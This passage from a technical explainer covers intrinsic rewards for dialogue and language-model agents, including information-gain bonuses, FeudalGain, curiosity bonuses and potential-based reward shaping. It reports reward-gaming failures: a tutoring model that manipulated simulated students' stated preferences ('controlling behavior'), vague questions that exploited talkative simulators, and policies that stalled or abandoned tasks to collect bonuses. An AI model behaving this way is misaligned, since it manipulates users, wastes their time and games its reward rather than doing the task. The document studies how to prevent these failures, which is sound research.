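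To address this, they train a separate model, the explorer, with the bonus and never deploy it. They collect its correct solutions, discard repetitive or overlong ones, keep the shortest for each problem, and use at most 500 to train a second model by imitation. The second model then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the bonus. With the training steps divided between the two models, the second model beat DAPO on maths, even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps, and avoided the loss of general knowledge.

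## Rewarding the system for learning what the user wants

Exploration bonuses should shrink to almost nothing as a system gains experience, but a reward for learning what the user wants should not, because the system has to find this out again in every conversation.

Researchers base such rewards on information gain, which is how much a user's answer changes what the system believes about that user. The information bonus in the movie-booking study instead rewarded learning how dialogues unfold in general.

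### A separate policy for asking questions

FeudalGain, the algorithm in *What does the user want?*, divides the policy in two. An asking policy chooses among requests, confirmations and questions that offer a choice of values. At each turn, a main policy either hands over to the asking policy or chooses another action itself, such as recommending a restaurant or saying goodbye. The main policy learns only from the task reward, and the asking policy only from information gain.

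Feudal Dialogue Management, an earlier system with a similar division, trained both parts on the task reward. A question cannot complete a booking by itself, so the asking policy earned −1 or 0 on each of its turns, and the reward for success always came on one of the other policy's turns. To get around this, the system recorded a "pass" for the asking policy whenever the other policy acted and trained the asking policy on those turns too, which in effect rewarded it for passing.

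Information gain gives the asking policy feedback after every question. If p is the belief about a slot before the question and q is the belief after the answer, the gain is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / m(v)], summed over the slot's values v.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Comparing q with p directly would give an infinite divergence whenever a value's probability rose from zero, which happens each time a user mentions something new. Comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m, avoids this. The result is 0 if the beliefs are identical and 1 if no value has a nonzero probability in both.

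The price question in the failed restaurant dialogue therefore scored 1. Before the confirmation, the beliefs about cheap, moderate and expensive were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and afterwards they were (0.95, 0.05, 0). The midpoint of the two distributions is (0.725, 0.175, 0.1), the two KL terms are 0.165 and 0.280, and half their sum is 0.22.

FeudalGain gives the asking policy a reward of +1 if the gain is at least 0.2 and −1 otherwise, which worked better in the researchers' experiments than using the gain directly. The table shows this reward for four changes in belief, along with the change in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Beliefs are listed in the order cheap, moderate, expensive, don't care, none.

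| Before | After | Gain | Reward | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.00 | +1 | +1.49 bits |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | +1 | −1.20 bits |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.03 | −1 | −0.29 bits |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.22 | +1 | +1.20 bits |

### What the reward measures

In the last row, the question earns +1 even though it takes the system from near certainty that the user wants somewhere cheap back to uncertainty. Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so losing information scores as highly as gaining it. The measure also doesn't account for whether the new belief is correct. If the recogniser mistakes "cheap" for "expensive", the price question still earns +1.

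Rewarding a fall in entropy instead would penalise the most useful question in the dialogue. The system starts out certain that the user has expressed no wish, so the entropy is zero, and the user's first answer raises it to 1.49 bits. To use entropy, a developer would first have to replace the initial "none" with a uniform distribution over the actual values.

The threshold also discourages some sensible confirmations. A confirmation that makes the system completely certain of a value reaches a gain of 0.2 only if the system's belief in that value had been about 65 per cent or lower. Confirming a value that the system believes with 80 per cent probability earns −1, the same as a question that achieves nothing. A developer might want a lower threshold if a wrong booking would be bad for users.

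The researchers reward only questions because users often volunteer information. For example, if the system recommends a restaurant, the user might reply that they would rather eat in the north of the city. The system's belief about the area the user wants then changes a great deal, but the system should not be rewarded for the change because it did not ask about the area.

Using two policies gives some further protection against unnecessary questions. The asking policy might earn more by asking extra questions, but it acts only when the main policy hands over to it. The main policy loses 1 for every turn and gets no reward for information gain, so it gains nothing by handing over once the system has enough information. This protection would be lost if the main policy also received the information reward.

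### FeudalGain in simulation and with people

The researchers trained FeudalGain on all 18 PyDial tasks, with 4,000 dialogues and ten random seeds for each. They compared it with published results for two versions of STRAC, another hierarchical learner. One version was trained on a single domain, and the other on three domains with three times as many dialogues. The table gives average percentage success rates across the six environments after 400 and 4,000 dialogues.

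| Policy | Cambridge | San Francisco | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeudalGain | 92.5 / 97.7 | 87.9 / 93.8 | 87.3 / 91.7 |
| STRAC, one domain | 86.4 / 96.4 | 81.7 / 91.3 | 81.0 / 89.8 |
| STRAC, three domains | 91.5 / 95.9 | 88.3 / 92.1 | 88.0 / 91.6 |
| Hand-written | 96.3 | 90.4 | 88.5 |

After 4,000 dialogues, FeudalGain succeeded more often than the hand-written policy in 16 of the 18 tasks. The exceptions were the two Cambridge environments without recognition errors, where the hand-written policy never failed. In the laptop domain, where a hand-written policy had beaten stochastic curiosity by at least 8 points, FeudalGain outperformed the hand-written policy in every environment.

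FeudalGain's advantage over single-domain STRAC was largest early in training and without action masks. After 400 dialogues in the laptop domain with no masks and no errors, FeudalGain succeeded in 84.7 per cent of dialogues and STRAC in 56.9 per cent. With the unfriendly user, FeudalGain did slightly worse than STRAC on the two larger domains, even though good questions should be more valuable when the user volunteers little.

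This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two systems also differ in architecture. The ablation study is more informative because it starts from the earlier Feudal system and changes one thing at a time, with 15 per cent semantic errors and masks on. Without its "pass" turns, Feudal did not learn at all from the task reward. Noisy networks made it more stable. Adding information gain then brought it close to its final performance after about 500 dialogues and nearly eliminated the differences between random seeds.

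In a further test at several error rates, the system trained with the information gain reward was clearly better after 200 training dialogues than the version trained without it. The gap had narrowed after 4,000. In simulation, then, the reward mainly makes learning faster and more reliable, and it improves the final policy by a smaller amount.

The trial with people also tested policies early in training. For each system, the researchers chose the policy whose performance was closest to average after 200 training dialogues and collected 400 dialogues between it and users. The users judged whether each dialogue had succeeded.

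| | FeudalGain | Feudal with noisy networks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 71% | 43% |
| Average turns | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Rating for asking when necessary | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Overall rating | 3.7 | 2.7 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The rating for asking when necessary matters most here because it concerns the behaviour the reward was meant to teach. Few studies of intrinsic rewards for dialogue have tested them with people, so this is unusually good evidence.

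The size of the gap calls for some caution, though. With the simulated user, the same two policies earned average rewards of 12.9 and 11.7. If the dialogues are equally long, that difference of 1.2 corresponds to only 6 points in success rate, compared with 28 points in the trial. Either success was much easier with the simulator than with people, or one of these two policies happened to suit people better. Four hundred conversations with one policy aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the trial doesn't show how the systems would compare after full training.

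### Learning what kind of person the user is

A tutor or health adviser also needs to learn about its user, but it has no slots to fill. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A second language model, kept fixed during training, estimated the probability of each preference from the conversation after each turn. The teaching model received an intrinsic reward based on this estimate, plus a general reward for good teaching.

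Wan and colleagues compared several versions of the reward. Below, P is the probability that the second model assigns to the student's true preference. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the trained teacher won against a teacher trained without an intrinsic reward. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the comparisons.

| Reward at each turn | Adapts to the student | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer activities | General quality |
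|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in P | 75.3 | 94.0 | 56.5 | 40.3 |
| Increase in log P | 74.0 | 94.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| P itself, minus chance | 63.0 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Any change in the estimate (KL) | 74.0 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 33.0 |
| Certainty of the estimate | 48.3 | 0.5 | 96.0 | 64.8 |

The reward for an increase in log P was the only one that won on both adaptation and general quality. Rewarding P itself led to longer conversations, and the reason is easy to see. If the first question raises P from 0.5 to 0.9 and it stays there for ten turns, a reward for P minus chance pays 0.4 every turn, or 4 in total. A reward for the increase pays 0.4 once. (It is a form of potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged.)

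The teacher receives the certainty reward when the second model is confident about the student's preference, whether or not it is right. Wan and colleagues found that the teacher raised this confidence by changing what students said. It tried to make every student look like the hands-on type, which they call "controlling behavior". In one sample conversation, the student asks for stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning too and proposes experiments, and the student soon agrees that they learn best by doing things.

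The same teacher won 64.8 per cent of the comparisons on general quality, the highest figure in the table. A developer who looked only at that score would have chosen a teacher that ignored nearly every student who wanted stories. The instructions for the quality judge did not mention the student's preference, so the judge was not asked to mark the teacher down for ignoring it.

FeudalGain's reward also doesn't depend on whether a belief is true, but this problem is less likely to arise in its setting. Asking about price is unlikely to make a user want an expensive restaurant, and PyDial's simulated users keep to their goals. A system that recommends products to real people would have more opportunity to influence what they want.

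Wan and colleagues also built an exercise-advice task in which each user has 20 attributes, five of which determine the best of eight recommendations. A scripted adviser that asked the right questions in order succeeded 88 per cent of the time. They report no results for a trained model on this task, so the evidence for the reward comes from a setting with only two kinds of student, some of whom stated their preference unprompted.

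### Measuring belief without slots

Language-model agents rarely keep a table of probabilities for each slot. Researchers can instead measure how likely a model considers the correct answer, with and without the user's latest reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.6, the gain is log 6, or about 1.8 with natural logarithms. Unlike FeudalGain's measure, this one is negative when a reply makes the correct answer less likely. The developer must know the correct answer during training, which is easy with a simulated user but usually impossible with a real one.

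Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used this kind of reward for 20 questions. The agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word, and earns a reward for each question that raises the probability it assigns to that word. With these rewards, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 24.8 per cent of games, compared with 16.5 per cent when it learned only from whole-game rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 24.4 per cent of games with only whole-game rewards, and the paper gives both 33.7 and 35.7 per cent for the same model with per-question rewards.

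The agents learned to ask fewer questions and repeat themselves less, although both versions already had penalties for extra turns and repetition. They also did better on tasks outside their training. In simulated customer service, the belief reward added 5 points to the success rate of the smaller model and 11 to that of the larger one. In an example from Auzina and colleagues, a customer's car vibrates when idling. The agent trained on whole-game rewards used nearly all of its 20 questions to ask about the make and model of the car and never found the fault. The agent with the belief reward asked about the engine, the oil and the spark plugs, and identified a worn engine mount on its tenth question.

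Auzina and colleagues set negative gains to zero, so a belief that rises, falls and rises again earns a reward for both rises. In principle, this encourages the same back-and-forth as FeudalGain's symmetric measure, but it gave the most stable training of the versions they tried, because large negative values had been outweighing the reward for winning. Training still collapsed when the bonus was weighted too heavily.

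For tool use, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* to step in when a tool call revealed missing information. It could ask the user a question or stay silent. Its reward was the gain above, averaged over the words of the user's full goal so that long goals did not count for more. They trained the model on retail tasks and tested it on airline tasks as well. The table shows success rates in per cent and the average number of times the model stepped in.

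| Clarifying model | Retail | Airline | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's opinion of each question | 18.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Trained on the probability of the goal after the reply | 15.6 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 1.3 |

Adding the clarifying model produced a small gain of about two of the 115 retail tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks, averaged over three runs. Training it on the goal's probability after the reply, without subtracting the probability before, gave worse results than having no clarifying model. That version gives a high reward whenever the goal is already clear from the conversation, even if the question adds nothing. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded P itself. Both results suggest that subtracting the earlier probability is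 essential.

### Which model should measure the gain

Deng and colleagues used the model being trained to measure its own gain, arguing that the reward should reflect that model's beliefs. The drawback is that the measure changes as the model trains. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this directly in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, using both clear and ambiguous questions about financial tables. For example, a user might ask for a figure without giving the year when the table covers two years.

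The final answers scored 0.795 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, when a frozen copy of the model measured the gain. The score fell to 0.607 when the current model measured its own gain. After a clarifying question, the score was 0.768 with the frozen copy and 0.359 with the current model.

The difference is large, but it comes from one training run of each kind. Auzina and colleagues got good results even though the agent measured its own beliefs, and a version that compared the beliefs with a slowly updated copy did worse. A frozen copy is still the safer starting point, because any change in the reward then reflects a change in the questions or the replies.

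### Deciding when to ask

Information gain scores only the questions the model asks, so it cannot penalize the model for answering an ambiguous request without asking anything. Li and colleagues therefore added a second reward at the end of each conversation, based on labels that marked each request as ambiguous or clear. The model received +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and −0.3 for failing to. For a clear request, it received −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly.

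They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each combination of the two rewards. The last two columns give the percentage of requests that the model asked a question about.

| Rewards besides answer quality | F1 | F1 after asking | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and timing | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
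| Timing only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

The timing reward made the model ask far more often, and information gain made the questions more useful. Without the timing reward, the share of questions that failed roughly doubled. In some failures, the model only restated the request. In others, it wrote a plausible reply itself instead of waiting for the user's.

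The combination also increased unnecessary questions. Only 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, about three in five of the conversations in which the full system asked something needed no question. The F1 score does not reflect this because it leaves out the user's effort in answering. On two general-knowledge tests outside its training, the model asked for clarification less often, on only 6 and 9 per cent of the questions.

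### Answers that change what happens next

A question may be pointless even if it reveals something new. Suppose the user asks for Thai food in the centre, and the database has only one such restaurant. A question about price would earn +1 from FeudalGain, because the belief about the price range changes completely. But if the user will accept the restaurant at any price, the recommendation stays the same.

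In decision theory, the value of information measures whether a question is worth asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines it as the expected value of continuing after the answer, minus the value of continuing without the question, minus the burden of asking. Suppose two matches are equally good, but the user would accept only one of them. Guessing succeeds half the time, so with a reward of 20 for success it earns 10 on average. If the extra turn carries a penalty of 1, a question that identifies the right match is worth 20 − 10 − 1 = 9. With only one match, the question is worth 20 − 20 − 1 = −1.

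Computing this exactly requires knowing how well every possible continuation would go. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier calculation that measures how much the user's reply changes the agent's next action. The method computes the probability of the agent's actual next action twice, once with the reply and once with the phrase "No information found." in its place. The reward is the average difference in log probability over the words of that action. If a customer gives a travel date and the agent then searches for flights on that date, the search would have been very unlikely without the reply, so the question that prompted the reply receives a large reward.

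This method does not need the correct answer, which makes it easier to apply than the other language-model rewards. It also provides a learning signal when every attempt at a task fails, whereas GRPO provides none. At the start of training on τ²-Bench, 76 to 81 per cent of groups of attempts had identical outcomes. Kong and colleagues give the information reward more weight in these groups and less when some attempts succeed and others fail.

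The gains varied by task. In a collaborative programming test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 42.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent under the best competing training method. On τ²-Bench, it scored 18.1 per cent in telecom and 18.8 in retail, while the best competitor scored 17.5 in both. When Kong and colleagues rewarded the model only for learning about the user, without the task reward, its scores fell to 11.2 and 12.5 per cent, lower than before training, so the agent also needs to learn to act on what it finds out.

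Kong and colleagues also prove that some information is necessary for success. If the user has one of M equally likely goals and the agent identifies it with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total reward must be at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1),

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). For eight goals and 90 per cent success, the minimum is about 1.56 with natural logarithms, or 2.25 bits. This is a little less than the 3 bits needed to identify one of eight goals with certainty.

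The proof compares the agent's action with its average behaviour over all the replies it might have received, but training compares it with the agent's behaviour after one fixed phrase, "No information found." The agent may respond to that phrase with an apology, which makes any ordinary next step seem to depend heavily on the actual reply. The reward can therefore exceed the true information. Kong and colleagues report that other placeholder phrases gave similar results, and that useful actions on τ²-Bench scored far higher than meaningless ones (0.380 against 0.017).

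*ECHO* (2026) argues that the reward for a question should depend on what the agent already knew when it asked, because a question in a successful conversation may have contributed nothing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with rewards of this kind matched leading models at a game of choosing clues.

### Vague questions and talkative users

An information reward depends on the user's reply as well as the question. If a simulated user describes their whole goal whenever the agent says "Could you tell me more?", that vague question earns the largest possible reward. Deng and colleagues found that a simulator this helpful let their model collect rewards without learning to ask properly. They replaced it with a strict simulator that reveals task details only in response to a specific, relevant question.

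The strict simulator fixes the training problem, but some real customers, unlike its simulated users, explain everything when asked an open question. For them, such a question may be the quickest way to start. A model trained only with users who volunteer little could end up asking five narrow questions where one broad one would do.

Kong and colleagues checked their own method for the same weakness. Among the 10 per cent of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8 per cent were targeted questions about something the task required and 12.4 per cent were generic open questions. Longer replies earned only slightly higher rewards. But when they stopped adjusting the weight of the information reward according to the task results, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

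Rewards that only count new facts are more vulnerable to this problem. *YIELD* (2026), which trains agents to conduct interviews, gives one point for each person, place, event or other fact that the respondent mentions for the first time. Items that the agent mentioned first earn nothing, so it can't gain points by listing names for the respondent to repeat. These rules prevent the simplest ways of gaming the reward, but a rambling answer full of irrelevant names still scores higher than a short one that answers the question.

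*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question if the answer reveals any of the information that the researchers had deliberately withheld from the model. It doesn't count pieces of information, so other details add nothing to the reward. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) does count them, but caps the reward for any one question and adds a term for how the conversation is likely to go afterwards. A question that elicits nothing new uses up one of the agent's turns. The cap is especially important for open questions, because further detail in a reply adds no reward once the cap is reached.

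## Setting the size and schedule of the bonus

Even when the reward for a single question is capped, bonuses add up over a conversation. Small bonuses on every turn can total more than the reward for completing the task, so a developer has to set the bonus coefficient η relative to the task reward.

### When stalling pays

Under the PyDial scheme, success adds 20 to the return, each turn subtracts 1, and a dialogue lasts at most 25 turns. If the bonus, scaled by η, averages c per turn, a success in 7 turns has a return of 13 + 7c, and a dialogue that stalls until it fails has a return of −25 + 25c.

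Every extra turn adds c − 1. Delay therefore pays once c exceeds 1, and the policy with the highest combined reward would keep the user talking and complete the task on the last turn allowed. Stalling to failure returns more than a prompt success when

−25 + 25c > 13 + 7c, which means c > 38/18, or about 2.1.

| Average bonus per turn, c | Success in 7 turns | Success in 25 turns | Failure in 25 turns |
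|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | −5 | −25 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 23.5 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5 | 30.5 | 57.5 | 37.5 |

A success on turn 25 always returns 20 more than a failure on turn 25, so a policy with perfect timing would never gain by failing. But real policies time their successes imperfectly, and one misheard word on the last turn is enough to make the booking fail.

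Discounting by 0.99 raises the two thresholds slightly, to about 1.2 and 2.2, because delay also postpones the reward for success. A bigger reward for success gives more protection against failure. With the movie-booking study's rewards of 40 for success and −10 for failure, stalling for 25 turns beats a prompt success only when c exceeds 3.8. Without discounting, however, delay still increases the return once c exceeds 1, because that threshold depends only on the turn penalty.

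### What the average leaves out

In the Cambridge experiments, Wesselmann chose the largest coefficient, η = 100, to cancel the turn penalty. That puts c at about 1 and the unscaled bonus at about 0.01 per turn. According to the table, dialogue length should then not affect the policy's return, while success should still add 20, yet no dialogue succeeded. At η = 10, c would have been about 0.1, well below both thresholds, but the success rate still declined after a promising start.

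This is partly because an average mixes actions with very different bonuses, while the policy learns to pick the ones that earn most. If one action earns a bonus of 3 and nine others earn 0.1 each, the average is 0.39, which looks harmless. But a policy that keeps taking the first action earns 3 per turn, enough to make failing the task worthwhile.

When Wesselmann tested the trained module, single requests earned bonuses of 0.043 and 0.052. If that test used η = 1, as the main experiments did, such requests would have earned 4 to 5 each at η = 100, about twice the threshold for failure.

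At η = 10, ordinary questions would have earned only about 0.5, so they don't explain the decline there. Total reward rose while successes disappeared, so the bonuses made up for roughly 20 points per lost success. The policy was presumably reaching turns with prediction errors many times the average. Wesselmann's plots of the error during training show tall spikes, especially when the module uses an encoder.

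The average bonus also changes during training. It falls as the bonus model learns and rises as the policy shifts toward whatever the model predicts badly. The unscaled bonus is therefore worth recording separately for each action, and again later in the run.

The break-even figure is best treated as an upper limit. The two coefficients that worked in Cambridge, 1 and 0.1, correspond to average bonuses of about 0.01 and 0.001 per turn. Over a seven-turn dialogue, either bonus adds up to less than 0.1 points, compared with 20 for success. A bonus this small can influence which of two similarly rated actions the policy tries, but it can hardly outweigh the task reward.

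### An added reward that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that does not change the best policy, whatever its size. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each step from s to s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof takes a few lines. Under the original reward r, the best values satisfy

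Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the original recursion with r + F in place of r and Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. The recursion has only one solution, so the best values under the new reward are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

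In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) adds that the same subtraction holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form can change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

In one of Klassen's examples, a bicycle must travel right to a goal worth 100, and each step has a reward of −1. If every step to the right earns an extra 3, riding one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If the added reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per step to the right, a step back loses an extra 3. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without any added reward.

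Any choice of Φ is safe in this sense, but some are more useful than others. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. It makes learning easy, but a developer who knew these values would already have solved the problem. A rough estimate can still help. For a restaurant system with three slots, Φ could be minus the number of unknown slots. Filling a slot would then add about 1 to the reward, which offsets the turn penalty for asking the question, and losing the slot again would subtract about 1.

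*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) replaces the hand-made estimate with the learner's current estimate of each state's value. It proves convergence for learners that store values in a table, but dialogue policies rarely store them that way.

The theorem also limits what a potential can achieve. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives F as a reward. Adding a potential therefore has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values, which is convenient for a neural network because its initial values are hard to set directly. But a fixed potential doesn't keep pushing the policy towards unfamiliar dialogues.

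### Dialogues that end at different times

The proof above covers tasks that go on indefinitely or end in a fixed goal state. Dialogues end in many states and after different numbers of turns, and this requires an extra condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaped rewards over N steps. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

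The system's actions determine when the dialogue ends and in which state, so they can influence γᴺΦ(s_N) but not Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state.

In Grześ's counterexample, a system can finish in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the state with no reward of its own has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

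Dialogue length affects the return even if all endings have the same potential. If that potential is −10 and γ is 0.99, the leftover term is −9.3 after 7 turns and −7.8 after 25, so the agent gains an extra 1.5 by stalling.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where a dialogue ends, even if it ends because it reached the turn limit. If another dialogue passes through the same state and continues, the state keeps its usual potential in that dialogue. Omitting the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had once suggested, is not enough, because unequal potentials one step earlier cause the same problem.

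### Certainty as a potential

A dialogue policy's state is already a belief about the user, so the shaping potential can measure certainty. The natural choice is the belief's negative entropy. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that a reward for reducing entropy is potential-based when γ is 1.

The table applies it to the price range. The system starts with four equally likely values (cheap, moderate, expensive and "don't care"), which is 2 bits of entropy. The later beliefs are those of the restaurant dialogue, except that a recognition error takes the system from near certainty back to doubt, and it has to ask again. For comparison, the last column gives FeudalGain's reward, which depends on the divergence between successive beliefs, starting from "none".

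| What happens | Fall in entropy, bits | FeudalGain |
|---|---|---|
| The user answers the price question | 0.51 | +1 |
| The user confirms "cheap" | 1.20 | +1 |
| A further question leaves the system confused | −1.20 | +1 |
| The user confirms "cheap" again | 1.20 | +1 |
| Total | 1.71 | +4 |
| Total without the detour | 1.71 | +2 |

Confusing the system and asking again earns nothing under the entropy reward, and each of the two extra turns still incurs a penalty of 1. The same behavior earns 2 under the divergence reward.

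No choice of potential could produce the divergence reward. With γ = 1, potential differences add up to zero whenever the belief returns to where it started. The divergence between two different beliefs is positive, so moving from one to the other and back always gives a positive total reward. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the divergence reward, and FeudalGain relies on its separate main policy to prevent needless questions.

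When the potential is set to zero at the end of a dialogue, the last turn earns a reward equal to whatever entropy remains. The entropy reward for the price slot then totals 2 bits in every dialogue, whether the system learned the price range or hung up at once. The policy gets credit sooner for a good question, but no extra total reward for learning more about the user.

Some developers may want to reward information gain itself and leave out the ending condition, but this can change the best policy. For example, asking about price is pointless when the user will accept the only matching restaurant at any price. But with a coefficient of 1, a question that settles four equally likely values earns a bonus of 2 and incurs a turn penalty of 1, so the policy gains by asking it. With the ending condition, a dialogue earns the same 2 bits with or without the question, so asking it only wastes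 a turn.

Like FeudalGain's reward, the potential doesn't depend on whether a belief is true. This can slow learning, but if the ending condition is met, it cannot make mishearing part of the best policy.

### Bonuses that change during training

Novelty and curiosity bonuses don't fit the theorem because a potential depends only on the state, while the bonus for a belief state also depends on how often the system has visited it or how well the bonus model has learned it. The same turn may receive a bonus of 1 in the tenth dialogue and 0.03 in the thousandth.

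Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, get around this by paying the bonus as usual and taking it all back on the last step. If the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the payment on the last of N steps is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

In a four-turn dialogue with bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the first three turns, the method subtracts 1.0 on the fourth turn without discounting, or 1.02 with γ = 0.99. It scales up each earlier bonus before subtracting it so that the bonuses cancel exactly after discounting.

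At any point in the dialogue, future bonuses will cancel against their own deductions. The current action cannot change the deduction for bonuses already received, so the best action is the same as without the bonus. Although the bonuses and deductions total zero, the bonus still helps because the learner learns about the immediate bonus long before it learns about the deduction at the end, and in the meantime it explores.

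Because most exploration bonuses are positive, taking them back on the last turn gives that turn a large negative reward, and a learner may at first conclude that ending a dialogue is bad. This is a problem for a booking system, which needs to end dialogues. Forbes and colleagues recommend subtracting the running average of the bonus from each bonus, which brings the expected deduction close to zero. They also describe a more general version that can take each bonus back earlier, as long as it does so exactly once and never before giving it. In two small grid worlds, their methods kept the learner from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

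The guarantee requires that a bonus not depend on the system's future actions, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates this condition. Curiosity and random network distillation bonuses meet this condition. The *InfoPO* reward does not meet it when the reward is credited to the question, because its size depends on what the agent does after the reply.

Lidayan and colleagues object that taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode treats information as worthless from then on. The objection applies to information that stays useful, such as how users react to a type of question, but usually not to information about one user's taste in food.

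Their alternative makes the potential depend on the whole training history instead of the current state. For example, the potential could be the number of different situations the system has met so far. They prove that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy under the combined reward eventually comes and stays within any given margin, however small, of the best policy for the task. This happens because a potential with an upper limit can't keep rising by the same amount forever.

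The simple restaurant system has 27 possible states, so the count can reach at most 27. With γ = 0.99, a count of 27 adds 0.99 × 27 − 27 = −0.27 to every turn, unintentionally increasing the turn penalty. When dialogues differ in length, this needs to be corrected by subtracting 27 from the potential, so that it rises to 0 instead and the extra penalty disappears.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the idea in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its rewards resemble those of a booking dialogue: each step costs 1, and the episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Three added rewards gave three different results:

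- Paying for the car's current distance from the valley floor produced a policy that avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus.
- Using that distance as an ordinary potential prevented this, but did not help the car learn.
- Using the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner and did not lead it to avoid the goal.

Prediction error doesn't qualify as it stands because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into an ordinary potential based on a frozen model's errors and the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of examples. For dialogue, those examples could be a thousand recorded turns. The system would then get no further bonus from an unpredictable user once the model could no longer improve on those turns.

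These results all concern the best policy, or what happens after enough training. They don't guarantee that DQN or PPO will find that policy in 4,000 dialogues, or that the bonus will save time. They do remove one possible cause of failure, with little extra computation. Even so, the dialogue experiments with curiosity and novelty bonuses used ordinary bonuses and relied on practical controls.

### What the dialogue studies used

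The table lists the settings that Wesselmann used for Cambridge restaurants, Wang and Chen used for the three booking domains, and Kamuni and colleagues used for MultiWOZ. L is the turn limit.

| Experiment | Task reward | Size of the bonus | Schedule | Preparation of the bonus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, Cambridge | +20; −1 per turn | η = 1 | Constant | About 1,000 recorded dialogues |
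| Curiosity, movies, restaurants and taxis | +2L; −L; −1 per turn | Average 0, standard deviation 1 | None reported | None reported |
| Curiosity, MultiWOZ | +40; −1 otherwise | η = 0.01 | None reported | 1,000 steps, or joint training |
| Distillation on acts, MultiWOZ | +40; −1 otherwise | η starts at 5.0 | Falls to 0.001 over 20,000 steps | 100 dialogues |
| Distillation on sentences, MultiWOZ | +40; −1 otherwise | η starts at 1.0 | Falls to 0.001 over 50,000 steps | 200 dialogues |

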